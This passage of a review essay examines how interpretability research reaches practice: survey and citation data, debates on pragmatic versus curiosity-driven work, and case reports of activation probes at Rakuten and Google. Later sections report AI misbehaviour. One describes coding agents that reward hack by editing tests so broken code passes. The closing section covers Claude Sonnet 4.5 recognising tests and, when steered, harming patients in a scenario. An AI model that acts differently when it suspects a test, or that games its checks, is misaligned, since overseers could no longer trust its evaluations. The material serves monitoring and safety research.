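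The count is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The most-cited papers include HotpotQA, a set of test questions from 2018, two years before the conferences had an interpretability track. Interpretability work did strongly influence the other 22 papers, but without the same count for an area such as machine translation, it's hard to know whether 22 is low.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from other areas that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. More than a third proposed a new method, so some interpretability research changes how people build models. That research may not be about models' internals, however, because Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language models, even if it studies only their behaviour. Their examples of influential work include a study of the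 worked examples in prompts and datasets for measuring stereotypes, both of which test what a model does with given inputs.

Orgad and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, later cited it as showing that interpretability's influence is "predominantly conceptual" and that researchers usually cite interpretability work without crediting it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This goes beyond the data, because the citation labels distinguish background, methods and results but don't record whether anyone changed a model.

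In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents considered interpretability research important. Even among those who worked on something else, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Respondents thought it mattered less for engineering large language models, where 31% called it not important and 47% somewhat important. That leaves about 22% who thought it very important, compared with 72% for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. Most thought that progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability findings, but still possible.

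Interpretability researchers gave their field less credit for that progress than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or may judge it by its average paper while outsiders read only the famous ones.

The survey can't show what deployers think. Of the 138 respondents, 57 were doctoral students, 27 were industry researchers, and only one was a practitioner who didn't do research, so the 31% figure is mostly researchers' opinion of what engineers need. The citation network can also miss use by deployers, because a clinic that installed a probe would not usually publish a paper citing the method. The network starts from two language conferences, while much mechanistic work appears at machine learning conferences or in blog posts.

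### Methods that other fields choose

Calderon and Reichart looked at interpretability research outside NLP as well as within it. They collected papers from roughly 2015 to mid-2024 and had a language model record each paper's field and method from its abstract. Of the 2,009 relevant papers, 1,495 came from NLP and computer science and 514 from other fields. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's method label for 92% of them.

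| Method | NLP, all papers | Other fields, all papers | NLP, papers using large language models, 2023–24 | Other fields, papers using large language models, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for parts of the input | 32.8% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| LIME or SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Explanations the model writes | 14.8% | 15.0% | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
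| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.2% | 1.8% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Grouping similar texts | 2.3% | 9.7% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Over the whole period, other fields produced nine papers that used mechanistic interpretability. The 2.6% in the last column represents only about three papers out of about 115. Probing accounts for 64% of the neuroscience papers, which often compare a model's activations with recordings of brain activity to learn about the brain rather than the model.

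The biggest change came with large language models. In nearly half of the papers from other fields that used one, researchers had the model explain its answers in words. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still dispute how reliable such explanations are. Still, the method appeals to doctors because they need no code to ask a closed model for an explanation.

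Calderon and Reichart group medicine and psychology together as health care, and they find that 66.5% of health-care papers explain individual outputs, compared with 57.3% in NLP and 25.0% in neuroscience. This focus suits someone treating one patient at a time, but it is a poor match for mechanistic interpretability, which usually describes how a model behaves in general. A hospital choosing a tool for thousands of patients would get more use from a general finding, but the person making that choice probably does not write papers about explaining diagnoses.

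There are no equivalent figures for law. The list of eleven fields given to the language model included economics and the humanities but not law, so the model would have classified a paper on predicting court decisions under another field.

Calderon and Reichart suggest that the overall pattern arises because people outside NLP care less about a model's internals and prefer methods with convenient software, such as LIME and SHAP. The second reason is easier to support from the counts, because researchers could be interested in internals and still publish few papers on them, just as the software teams could be interested and not mention them.

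### What researchers get credit for

Suppose a doctoral student has built a probe that detects invented test results in summaries written by one open model. She could spend the next year making it work for a clinic, which would mean persuading doctors to label thousands of sentences, comparing the probe with a good prompt and an LLM judge, and repeating the work when the clinic changes its model. She might find that the prompt works just as well. Or she could design a new kind of sparse autoencoder and show that it reconstructs activations more accurately than the last one.

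Developing a new interpretability method is a safer route to publication than applying an existing one. Orgad and colleagues write that a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, without showing that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Other machine learning researchers face the same bias towards novelty, but they usually have to show better results on a benchmark the whole field recognises. Interpretability has few agreed tests of success, so a researcher can work for years without learning whether a method is useful for a practical task.

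Orgad and colleagues base this argument on experience and don't measure how reviewers treat the two kinds of paper. The citation averages that Calderon and Reichart collected fit the argument. Mechanistic papers in NLP averaged 27.3 citations, compared with 7.4 for papers using LIME or SHAP, ready-made tools that other fields often choose. Interpretability papers of all kinds averaged 20.9 citations in NLP and 7.8 elsewhere. These averages give the student no reason to move to medicine, but they don't show that she would get 13 fewer citations there, because fields differ in how much they cite and a few famous papers can raise an average a lot.

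Even researchers who want to be useful find it difficult. In 2025, the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said the work wasn't actionable enough. Researchers who chose this workshop presumably thought their work was practical, so the share across the field may well be higher. But one critical reviewer was enough to count a submission, and no other workshop provides a comparison.

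Orgad and colleagues propose judging papers by how precisely they describe the action they recommend and how well the researchers have tested it. A 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues would rank low on both scales because it described certain layers of a model as a memory that stores facts but recommended no action. Later researchers built on that idea to edit individual facts in a model's weights and tested the edits, which puts their work near the top of both scales.

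A paper can reach the top of both scales without affecting any deployed product. The examples Orgad and colleagues place there are mostly research methods, such as fact editing and a form of fine-tuning. Only one, Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit of Claude, concerns a commercial model. If reviewers adopted these scales, the student would get credit for showing that her probe beats a prompt on real summaries, but not for the months of maintenance that follow, which someone at the clinic or a vendor would have to be paid to do.

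Reducing the effort that applied work takes would also help, since researchers may then do it even for a weak reward. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov calls for automation and AI agents to make the methods practical for the complex tasks people now give to language models. Doctors would still have to decide which statements in a summary are wrong.

### Whether interpretability has to be useful

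Researchers disagree about whether more of them should do applied work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, favors such work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on specific problems.

The team argues that more capable models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and that attempts at complete reverse-engineering have made disappointing progress. But it thinks the strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have an impact.

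One of the team's case studies is sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a better score would make possible. The team learned far more from testing autoencoders on actual tasks, such as comparing them with linear probes on harmful requests.

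The team now starts from a distant goal and picks a "proxy task" that can be measured on current models and should track progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, and develops new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks, after which they look for a task that tests what they found. The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might pass its test even if it catches only models that write "I should lie now".

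If the clinic adopted this approach, its proxy task might be to find unsupported statements in 300 summaries that doctors had already checked. It would try a prompt first, and if that worked, the project would end before anyone recorded the model's activations. Judging research by its usefulness should therefore give deployers better tools, but not necessarily more tools based on interpretability.

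David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded to the DeepMind team in a workshop talk that same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of Venetian glassmakers who, around 1600, did valuable practical work by making spectacles. Galileo then used the same glass to build a telescope, pointed it at the sky instead of looking for ships, and found moons around Jupiter that he could not have predicted. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart a second example of intelligence and study what thinking is.

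Bau also sees value in practical work. He divides his lab's research into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and basic science, and he considers helping people learn the most important of the three. As an example, he recommends a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn. With Ahsan and colleagues, Bau also patched a patient's gender into a medical prompt, which is about as close to clinical practice as mechanistic interpretability has come.

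A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he hoped the telescope would help settle whether the Earth moved. Bau agreed and revised his text. He and the DeepMind team now both want researchers to choose important questions, and they disagree mainly about how soon the answers should be useful. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that such a limit would have ruled out Newton and Darwin, who could not have foreseen what their theories would change.

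These historical examples show that curiosity can produce enormous benefits, but not how often it does, because we remember people like Galileo who found something. The DeepMind team's year with sparse autoencoders is more relevant, but it is also only one case. Neither side's argument gives a deployer much reason to expect help soon from research done without an application in mind, and Bau doesn't promise any.

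Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They want the field to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability because they doubt its aim is achievable. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short description were enough, developers could have built a far smaller model. The short description leaves out unusual cases, which are often where models do harm.

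Critics point to the poor record of interpretability methods. One method that highlights the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components explained less of its behavior when the format of the task changed slightly.

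The argument from size is convincing against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against a partial one. The clinic wants to know whether a particular scan result came from the notes, and a probe can help answer that yes-or-no question without summarising the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott might accept this, because they object to building up an explanation from individual neurons and circuits. They favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. A deployer who took their advice could still use probes and steering, provided it had access to the model's activations.

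*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for more investment in interpretability. Amodei writes that developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour in a system they don't understand, and that output tests are unreliable if the model might be deceptive. He compares good interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal many kinds of fault. He thinks it will probably arrive within five to ten years, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he admits there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

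Amodei also makes a commercial argument. He says that some financial and safety-critical businesses avoid AI because they can't put limits on its errors, and that the law requires explanations in mortgage lending that opaque models can't provide. The first point is stronger for deployers because it takes many tests without an error to rule out a rare failure. An explanation can often satisfy the law without describing a model's internals.

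Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and Amodei told competitors to invest too if they didn't want that to happen. Such a company, unlike the doctoral student, has a reason to turn findings into products. It also has a reason to keep the details to itself. If it does, customers might benefit from research that other vendors can't copy.

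### Safety funding and everyday problems

The DeepMind team considers research useful if it helps ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turns out well. Its proxy tasks include uncovering a model's hidden goals and stopping a model from behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. The team would be unlikely to choose a task about an invented ultrasound, although it says its approach would be roughly the same if it had other goals.

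Orgad and colleagues cite several writers who consider safety the only goal that matters. Some also worry that interpretability findings could make models more capable, and therefore more dangerous. A researcher who believed this would have a reason to avoid helping software teams build better products, regardless of what journals and conferences rewarded.

The claim that safety funding has drawn people away from everyday problems is harder to establish. Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that attention to mechanistic interpretability depends too much on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", but they give no figures for grants or for what the recipients would have done otherwise. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If safety money paid for much of that growth, it may have created new jobs rather than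 taken people away from clinics.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff. Even if all of them moved to hospitals, law firms and software companies, few of the teams deploying language models would ever meet one.

The survey by Mosbach and colleagues provides some evidence that safety is not the main distraction. Only 21 of the 138 respondents (15%) named safety as one of their research areas, while 54 (39%) named the science of language models, which includes interpretability. Yet when respondents were asked what interpretability research lacks, practical use was among the most common answers. Neglect of applications is therefore a problem even among researchers who mostly don't work on safety, and the rewards for novelty would explain it even if safety grants played no part.

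Safety funders also pay for work with broader aims. Orgad and colleagues argue explicitly for aims beyond safety, and three of the paper's 12 co-authors acknowledge support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research. One of the three is Byron Wallace, who worked on the study of patient gender and race. Another of the 12 has funding from ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, under a programme on safe and explainable AI, so safety grants aren't the only source of money for this work.

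The same people and tools often serve both safety research and practical use. Nanda co-wrote the paper by Obeso and colleagues on detecting invented names and dates, which is much closer to what a lawyer or doctor needs than a test for hidden goals. A probe for cyber misuse needs the same serving software as a probe for invented test results. A clinic could benefit from both the people and the software in safety research if someone collected the medical labels needed to train a probe.

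Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who worked on AxBench, strongly supports interpretability, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He points out that interpretability has already helped improve models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns in a text, led to better designs for a different type of network. But he can't name a comparable success in safety.

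Potts's example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. If he had to vouch for a model's safety, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests stop working.

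Potts suggests where the field could find successes, but he doesn't claim that safety funding has crowded out other work. Showing that would require comparing what researchers worked on before and after they received safety grants, or comparing recipients with similar researchers whose applications were rejected. For now, it seems likely that safety funding influences which problems mechanistic researchers choose, but less likely that they would turn to clinical summaries without it. A funder who wanted them to study clinical summaries could pay doctors to label a large set and publish it. That would give the student a recognised test to beat and spare her the labelling, which is the part of the job that earns the least credit.

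## Case reports of monitors that read internal states in live products

Some companies already use probes in public products. In 2025 the Japanese internet company Rakuten reported using one to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. In January 2026 Google reported using probes to detect people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Both companies' probes check what users write, whereas the clinic's would have to check what the model writes, which is harder. The two cases still give a good idea of when a company will run a probe on live traffic.

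### Finding personal data at Rakuten

When a customer types a name or phone number into a chat with one of its AI agents, Rakuten wants to remove it before the message goes any further, for instance to an outside company's model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how Rakuten did this. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software and services, supplied the technology, and employees of both companies wrote the report.

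Rakuten's detector for personal data had to work in English and Japanese, miss very little, and require little enough computation to run on every message. Rakuten didn't want to train it on customers' real details, so the team used messages generated by a language model. Real messages vary more in format and length and contain a different mix of personal data, so a detector could do well on the generated messages and still fail in use.

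Suppose a customer writes, "Please deliver it to Yuki Tanaka on Friday." The agent's main model will write the reply. Alongside it, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the same message only to produce activations. The software takes the 4,096 activations for each token at the end of layer 12 and passes them through a sparse autoencoder:

z = TopK(W · h)

Here h is the token's list of activations, and W is a table of weights that turns h into 32,768 numbers. TopK keeps the largest numbers across the passage and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a few active features for each token. For "Tanaka", one might respond to surnames and another to people who receive parcels.

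A classifier then uses these features to label the token as a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The classifier is a random forest, which runs the features through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, and takes the most common label. If that label is "personal name", the software can remove "Tanaka" from the message.

The team first trained the autoencoder on ordinary English and Japanese web text, which needed no labels, then kept it fixed while training the random forest on the invented messages. An ordinary probe omits the autoencoder and gives h directly to a classifier.

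On real messages, the sparse-autoencoder probe found more of the personal data than any other probe the team tried, and it lost less accuracy when moved from invented to real data. This surprised Goodfire, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such advantage. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a bigger difference between training and real data, an autoencoder with fewer features, and the large amount of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. Tests on invented data provide some evidence for the last reason. The sparse-autoencoder probe did better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone, although the Japanese test used a different version of Llama. A clinic that works in English might therefore do just as well with an ordinary probe.

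The probe's strongest competitor was an ordinary fine-tuned model. The team trained DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, to label personal data directly. The two methods did equally well when a detection counted only if it covered exactly the right tokens. DeBERTa did better when covering half of them was enough. (That is a lenient standard for privacy. A detector that marked five tokens of an eight-token address would pass, even if the other three gave the house number.)

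Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company already running Llama could add a probe to detect passport numbers, for example, with almost no extra computation and without disturbing its existing detectors. Whether probes save computation overall depends on how many detectors the company needs. If DeBERTa had 400 million parameters, a twentieth of Llama's eight billion, running about 20 separate DeBERTa detectors would take as much computation as running one Llama shared by all the probes. The company could also train one DeBERTa to find several kinds of data.

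### What the reported savings mean

Goodfire's report says the probe cost 10 to 500 times less than LLM judges of similar accuracy. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, an undated sales page, gives a range of 15 to 500 times. The report's low figure comes from a comparison with GPT-5 Mini, and its high figure from one with Claude Opus 4.1. The low figure is more useful, since a company that could get similar results from GPT-5 Mini would have little reason to pay for Opus to detect phone numbers. Ordinary probes on Llama would save as much, so the saving supports using small models and probes in general, not sparse autoencoders.

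When the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B itself to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe on its activations. Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models about unsupported content. Part of the gap must come from training, because the team trained the probe for this task but only prompted the model. DeBERTa's results show that training a small model to give the answer directly also works.

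### What is known independently about Rakuten

Two Rakuten managers confirmed part of Goodfire's account in an October 2025 presentation to a committee of Japan's communications ministry. Saito and Hirate (2025), in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* ("On AI safety measures in the Rakuten Group"), describe a filter that masks personal data in an assistant for mobile phone customers. They mention a Japanese patent on the masking method, whose application number dates from 2023, the year before Rakuten and Goodfire began working together. The slides mention neither Goodfire nor sparse autoencoders, and the assistant may not be the product that Goodfire's report describes.

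There is good evidence that Rakuten filters personal data, but the claim that it uses a sparse autoencoder to do so rests on the report Rakuten wrote with its supplier. Both dated accounts are from 2025, so they can't show whether the probe is still in use. The 44 million people in the sales page's title are Rakuten's monthly users in Japan, and far fewer may use its AI agents.

A company starting the same project today could use OpenAI's Privacy Filter instead of building a probe. Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal data in text.

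The ministry slides also describe how Rakuten dealt with wrong answers, which is closer to the clinic's problem. At first, slightly under 70% of the mobile assistant's answers were correct, and the biggest cause of errors was retrieving the wrong web page. For more than six months, Rakuten had people check customers' questions, the retrieved pages and the answers by hand. By the assistant's release in December 2024, its accuracy had passed the company's target of 85%. Saito and Hirate also mention a patented method for making answers more accurate, which uses the language model's output. Rakuten, one of the first companies to report using a sparse autoencoder in a product, thus describes fighting hallucinations with the same kind of evidence as the software teams in the surveys.

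### Detecting requests for cyberattacks on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built and tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the model's activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder. Google used probes mainly to save money. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running Gemini, while a probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

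Requests for attacks can look much like ordinary security work. A student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer might ask Gemini to look for weaknesses in her own code. The simplest probe gives every token in the prompt a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the probe's list of weights, and n is the number of tokens. The software adds a constant and treats the prompt as an attack if the result is above a threshold.

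Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost −1, so a probe with a threshold of 0 would flag the short prompt and miss the long one. Programmers send Gemini whole codebases, so Google had to deal with this problem.

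Another option is to take the highest score anywhere in the prompt. Length then no longer hides a harmful request, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one token with a misleadingly high score. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Both sums cover the ten tokens ending at token t. vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a weight that the probe also computes from the activations, so that the most informative tokens can count more. In the example, a run of ten tokens inside the harmful request averages 5 no matter how much code surrounds it, while a single odd token elsewhere has less effect. The selected probe does this with ten sets of weights.

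They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on both short and long ones, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
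| The same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Highest token scores (20 sets of weights) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The last column also includes tests on conversations, security questions and disguised requests. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are harmless.

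Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Changing the formula worked nearly as well and cost much less. Goodfire's team had run into a similar problem, and it cut Rakuten's messages into passages of at most 128 tokens partly because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer.

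According to a caption in the paper, the probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the results don't quite support the claim about performance. Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an error of 2.21%, both did slightly better overall than the selected probe, although the margins of error are wide. The probe did beat Flash on harmless questions about security, raising false alarms on 6.71% of them, compared with 14.09% for Flash.

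### The cost of a cascade

Used alone, the selected probe would raise too many false alarms. Suppose Gemini received a million short requests a day and 100 of them were attacks. At the error rates in the tests, the probe would catch about 91 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless requests. A cascade reduces this problem by asking a language model about the doubtful cases. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

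- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the request counts as an attack.
- If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

Let N be the number of requests, p the cost of running the probe once, L the cost of asking the language model once, and f the fraction of requests that fall between the thresholds. The total cost is

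C = N · (p + f · L)

If the language model cost one cent per request, checking all million requests with it would cost $10,000 a day. The probe would cost $1, a ten-thousandth of that price. Kramár and colleagues found the lowest error with a cascade that called Flash in about 8% of cases. At that rate, the cascade would cost $1 + 80,000 × $0.01 = $801 a day, about a twelfth of the full price.

They also report a cheaper setting that still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost, or $200 in the example. After paying for the probe, $199 is left for the language model, enough for 19,900 requests, or about 2% of the total. The setting that made the fewest errors cost about four times as much as this one.

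The 8% figure is uncertain because the same setting is listed in an appendix as passing on only about 3% of requests, which would cost $301. The figures may differ because 8% is a share of the cost and the doubtful requests were longer than average. The margins of error for most settings also overlap, so the ranking of the cascades is less certain than the savings.

Nearly all the cost comes from running the language model, Flash. A probe ten times as expensive would add only $9 a day, so Google can afford a more elaborate one if it leaves fewer doubtful cases. Sending more cases to Flash reduced the error only up to a point, after which the error rose again, so the probe must have been more accurate than Flash on the clearest cases.

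Determined attackers can still get some requests past both the probes and the language models, and Kramár and colleagues don't expect their methods to do much to prevent this.

The paper reports that its findings informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. Everyone who wrote it works at Google DeepMind, and its error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. It therefore supports the claim that Google uses probes, but it doesn't show how many attacks they stop or how many customers they wrongly interrupt. Google has since released newer models, each of which would need a retrained probe.

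### Why these companies could use probes

Rakuten and Google both had narrow targets. Rakuten wanted to find four kinds of personal data, and Google started with one kind of misuse. Experts in computer security chose and labelled the short attack prompts, and the training set contained only 3,175 prompts. By comparison, the cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI used more than a million labelled examples. The smaller figure is encouraging for smaller organisations, since a hospital could plausibly label 3,000 summaries.

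Rakuten's approach to labels would be harder to copy in a probe for invented test results. A language model can produce realistic training data for phone numbers, because an invented number looks much like a real one. But a probe for test results has to detect what happens in the model's activations when it makes something up, and the model may process false results that people write into summaries quite differently from its own mistakes. CH-Wang and colleagues' probe for news summaries had this problem.

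Both companies could easily get access to model weights. Google owns Gemini, and Rakuten ran Llama as a second model, so its main model could be closed. A smaller company with an open model can now also use software such as Khatri's library to run a probe inside a serving engine. But Google had unusual resources for designing probes. It used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs.

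Cost was probably the most important condition, because both companies check a huge number of messages. At one cent per check, an LLM judge would cost the clinic with 200 summaries a day about $2 a day, or $730 a year. A probe 500 times cheaper would save nearly all of that, but the savings wouldn't cover a week of an engineer's time. The clinic would need another reason to build one, such as better accuracy or a faster warning. A vendor that served thousands of clinics would be in a position more like Google's, because it would check many more summaries.

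A false alarm also did little harm in both designs. If Rakuten's filter removes a harmless word, the agent can usually still answer, and Google's cascade sends doubtful requests to another model before anyone has to look at them. In the clinic, each false alarm takes up a doctor's time. False alarms could also be a problem in coding tools, where sessions are long and interruptions are annoying. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them about a million tokens long, and it flagged 0.56%. Each of the three LLM judges they tried flagged at most 0.09%, but the judges scored whole sessions, while the probe scored every token. At those rates, a company with 100,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 560 false alarms from the probe and at most 90 from a judge, which is a good reason to use a cascade.

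Rakuten's filter would be easier to transfer to medicine and law than a hallucination probe, because clinics and law firms also want to remove names and addresses before sending documents to a closed model. They would have to add categories such as patient numbers, and they should first compare any probe with a model such as Privacy Filter.

Software teams may find probes more useful for catching AI agents that cheat than for finding phone numbers, because a cheating agent can corrupt the tests used to check its output. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that broken code passes. An engineer who saw only the test result wouldn't notice, though one who read the agent's changes could. Goodfire reports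 a clear signal in the activations when models reward hack.

### Whether a probe explains a mechanism

These monitors use evidence from inside the model, but they don't explain its mechanisms. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an influential definition by Elhage and colleagues of mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", the type of network behind current language models. A probe shows only that activations differ between two kinds of text, not how the model computed that difference or whether the model uses it for anything.

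In Rakuten's case, Llama doesn't write the agent's replies, so even a full account of how it recognises surnames wouldn't explain why the agent gave a particular answer. Rakuten uses Llama much as it might use any other text classifier, except that it takes the result from the middle of the network instead of the end. Google's probe does read Gemini, the model that will answer the user, but it is meant to detect harmful requests, not to explain how Gemini will respond to them.

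The sparse autoencoder brings Rakuten's probe a little closer to an explanation, because an engineer could check which features the random forest relied on and might discover that it was detecting the word "deliver" instead of names. Goodfire says its early checks found the features very interpretable, but it left those results out of the report. To show that Llama itself used a feature to represent surnames, researchers would also have to change that feature and see whether Llama's behaviour changed as expected, but Rakuten didn't need to know this to remove names from messages.

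Google's trouble with long prompts came mostly from the probe rather than from Gemini. The team found the problem through input-output testing of the probe on long prompts, and fixed it by changing how the probe combined its scores. Neither step required working out how Gemini processes a million tokens of code.

Interpretability research still deserves some of the credit. Researchers first used linear probes in 2016 to study what information a network's layers contain, and only later used them as monitors. The finding that simple classifiers can read useful information from activations seems to be actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense. Without it, Google would presumably have had to pay for more LLM judges or check fewer requests.

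A detector that is easier to explain can be less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for single neurons in open models whose role a person can describe, and used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with good labels will therefore tend to choose the trained classifier, whether or not anyone can explain it. Such neurons could be more attractive to a team with an open model and no labels, as most clinics would be at the start. However, Shone and Dunlap tested them on harmful text, not on invented medical findings.

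## Case reports of findings that reach users through the model developer

Rakuten and Google ran probes alongside models that were already in use. A developer can also act on a finding earlier, by changing the model before a clinic or law firm receives it. Showing this requires evidence that someone found something inside a model, that a developer made a decision because of it, and that the result reached a released product. The best-documented cases concern how models handle long texts and how they can be made to fit into less memory. Developers have also published plenty of analysis of how models behave, but little evidence that it changed a product.

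### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long report on the model's training and tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured a rate of 16.6% in its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, tests of its outputs will make it look safer than it is.

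Anthropic's researchers looked for this recognition in the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. On tests that tempted the model to misbehave, the features whose activity had grown most included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The researchers then weakened such features while the model ran. In one scenario, the model controlled an industrial site that was polluting a river. It normally called the scenario a test and refused to take part, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature weakened, it kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients.

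Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had found grounds for the same suspicion from outputs alone. An early version of the model was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning mentioned a test, but Apollo couldn't tell how much of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. Anthropic used steering to test the effect directly, including in runs where the model wrote nothing about a test.

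However, Anthropic's experiment may have measured gullibility as well as test recognition. A model that is worse at noticing fake or suspicious content may also be worse at noticing a real fraudster, and the steered model's most common failure was to go along with harmful instructions. The features also predicted good and bad behaviour only weakly in 1,000 runs without steering. Even under the strongest steering, the model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

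The card doesn't show that any of this internal evidence changed the release. Anthropic says it chose the model's level of protection after automated tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and doesn't mention activations in explaining that choice. The internal evidence may have reassured the people who approved the release, but Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action requires that they would have decided differently without it.

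The researchers' main practical advice was to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic had already started doing so, based on the model's outputs. It had added a second language model that rejected implausible scenarios, which cut the first model's remarks about being tested by about a quarter and raised its rate of misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

Later cards continue the same work. One from Anthropic has a section on training procedures and monitoring for cases where the model says it is being tested, followed by more steering experiments. A developer could find such cases by reading the model's output and change the training to reduce them without any internal evidence. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. It found only modest effects on behaviour and called this "a trend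 worthy of close observation". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" in that model. Internal analysis has evidently become a regular part of Anthropic's audits, but Anthropic has published much less about what it decided as a result.

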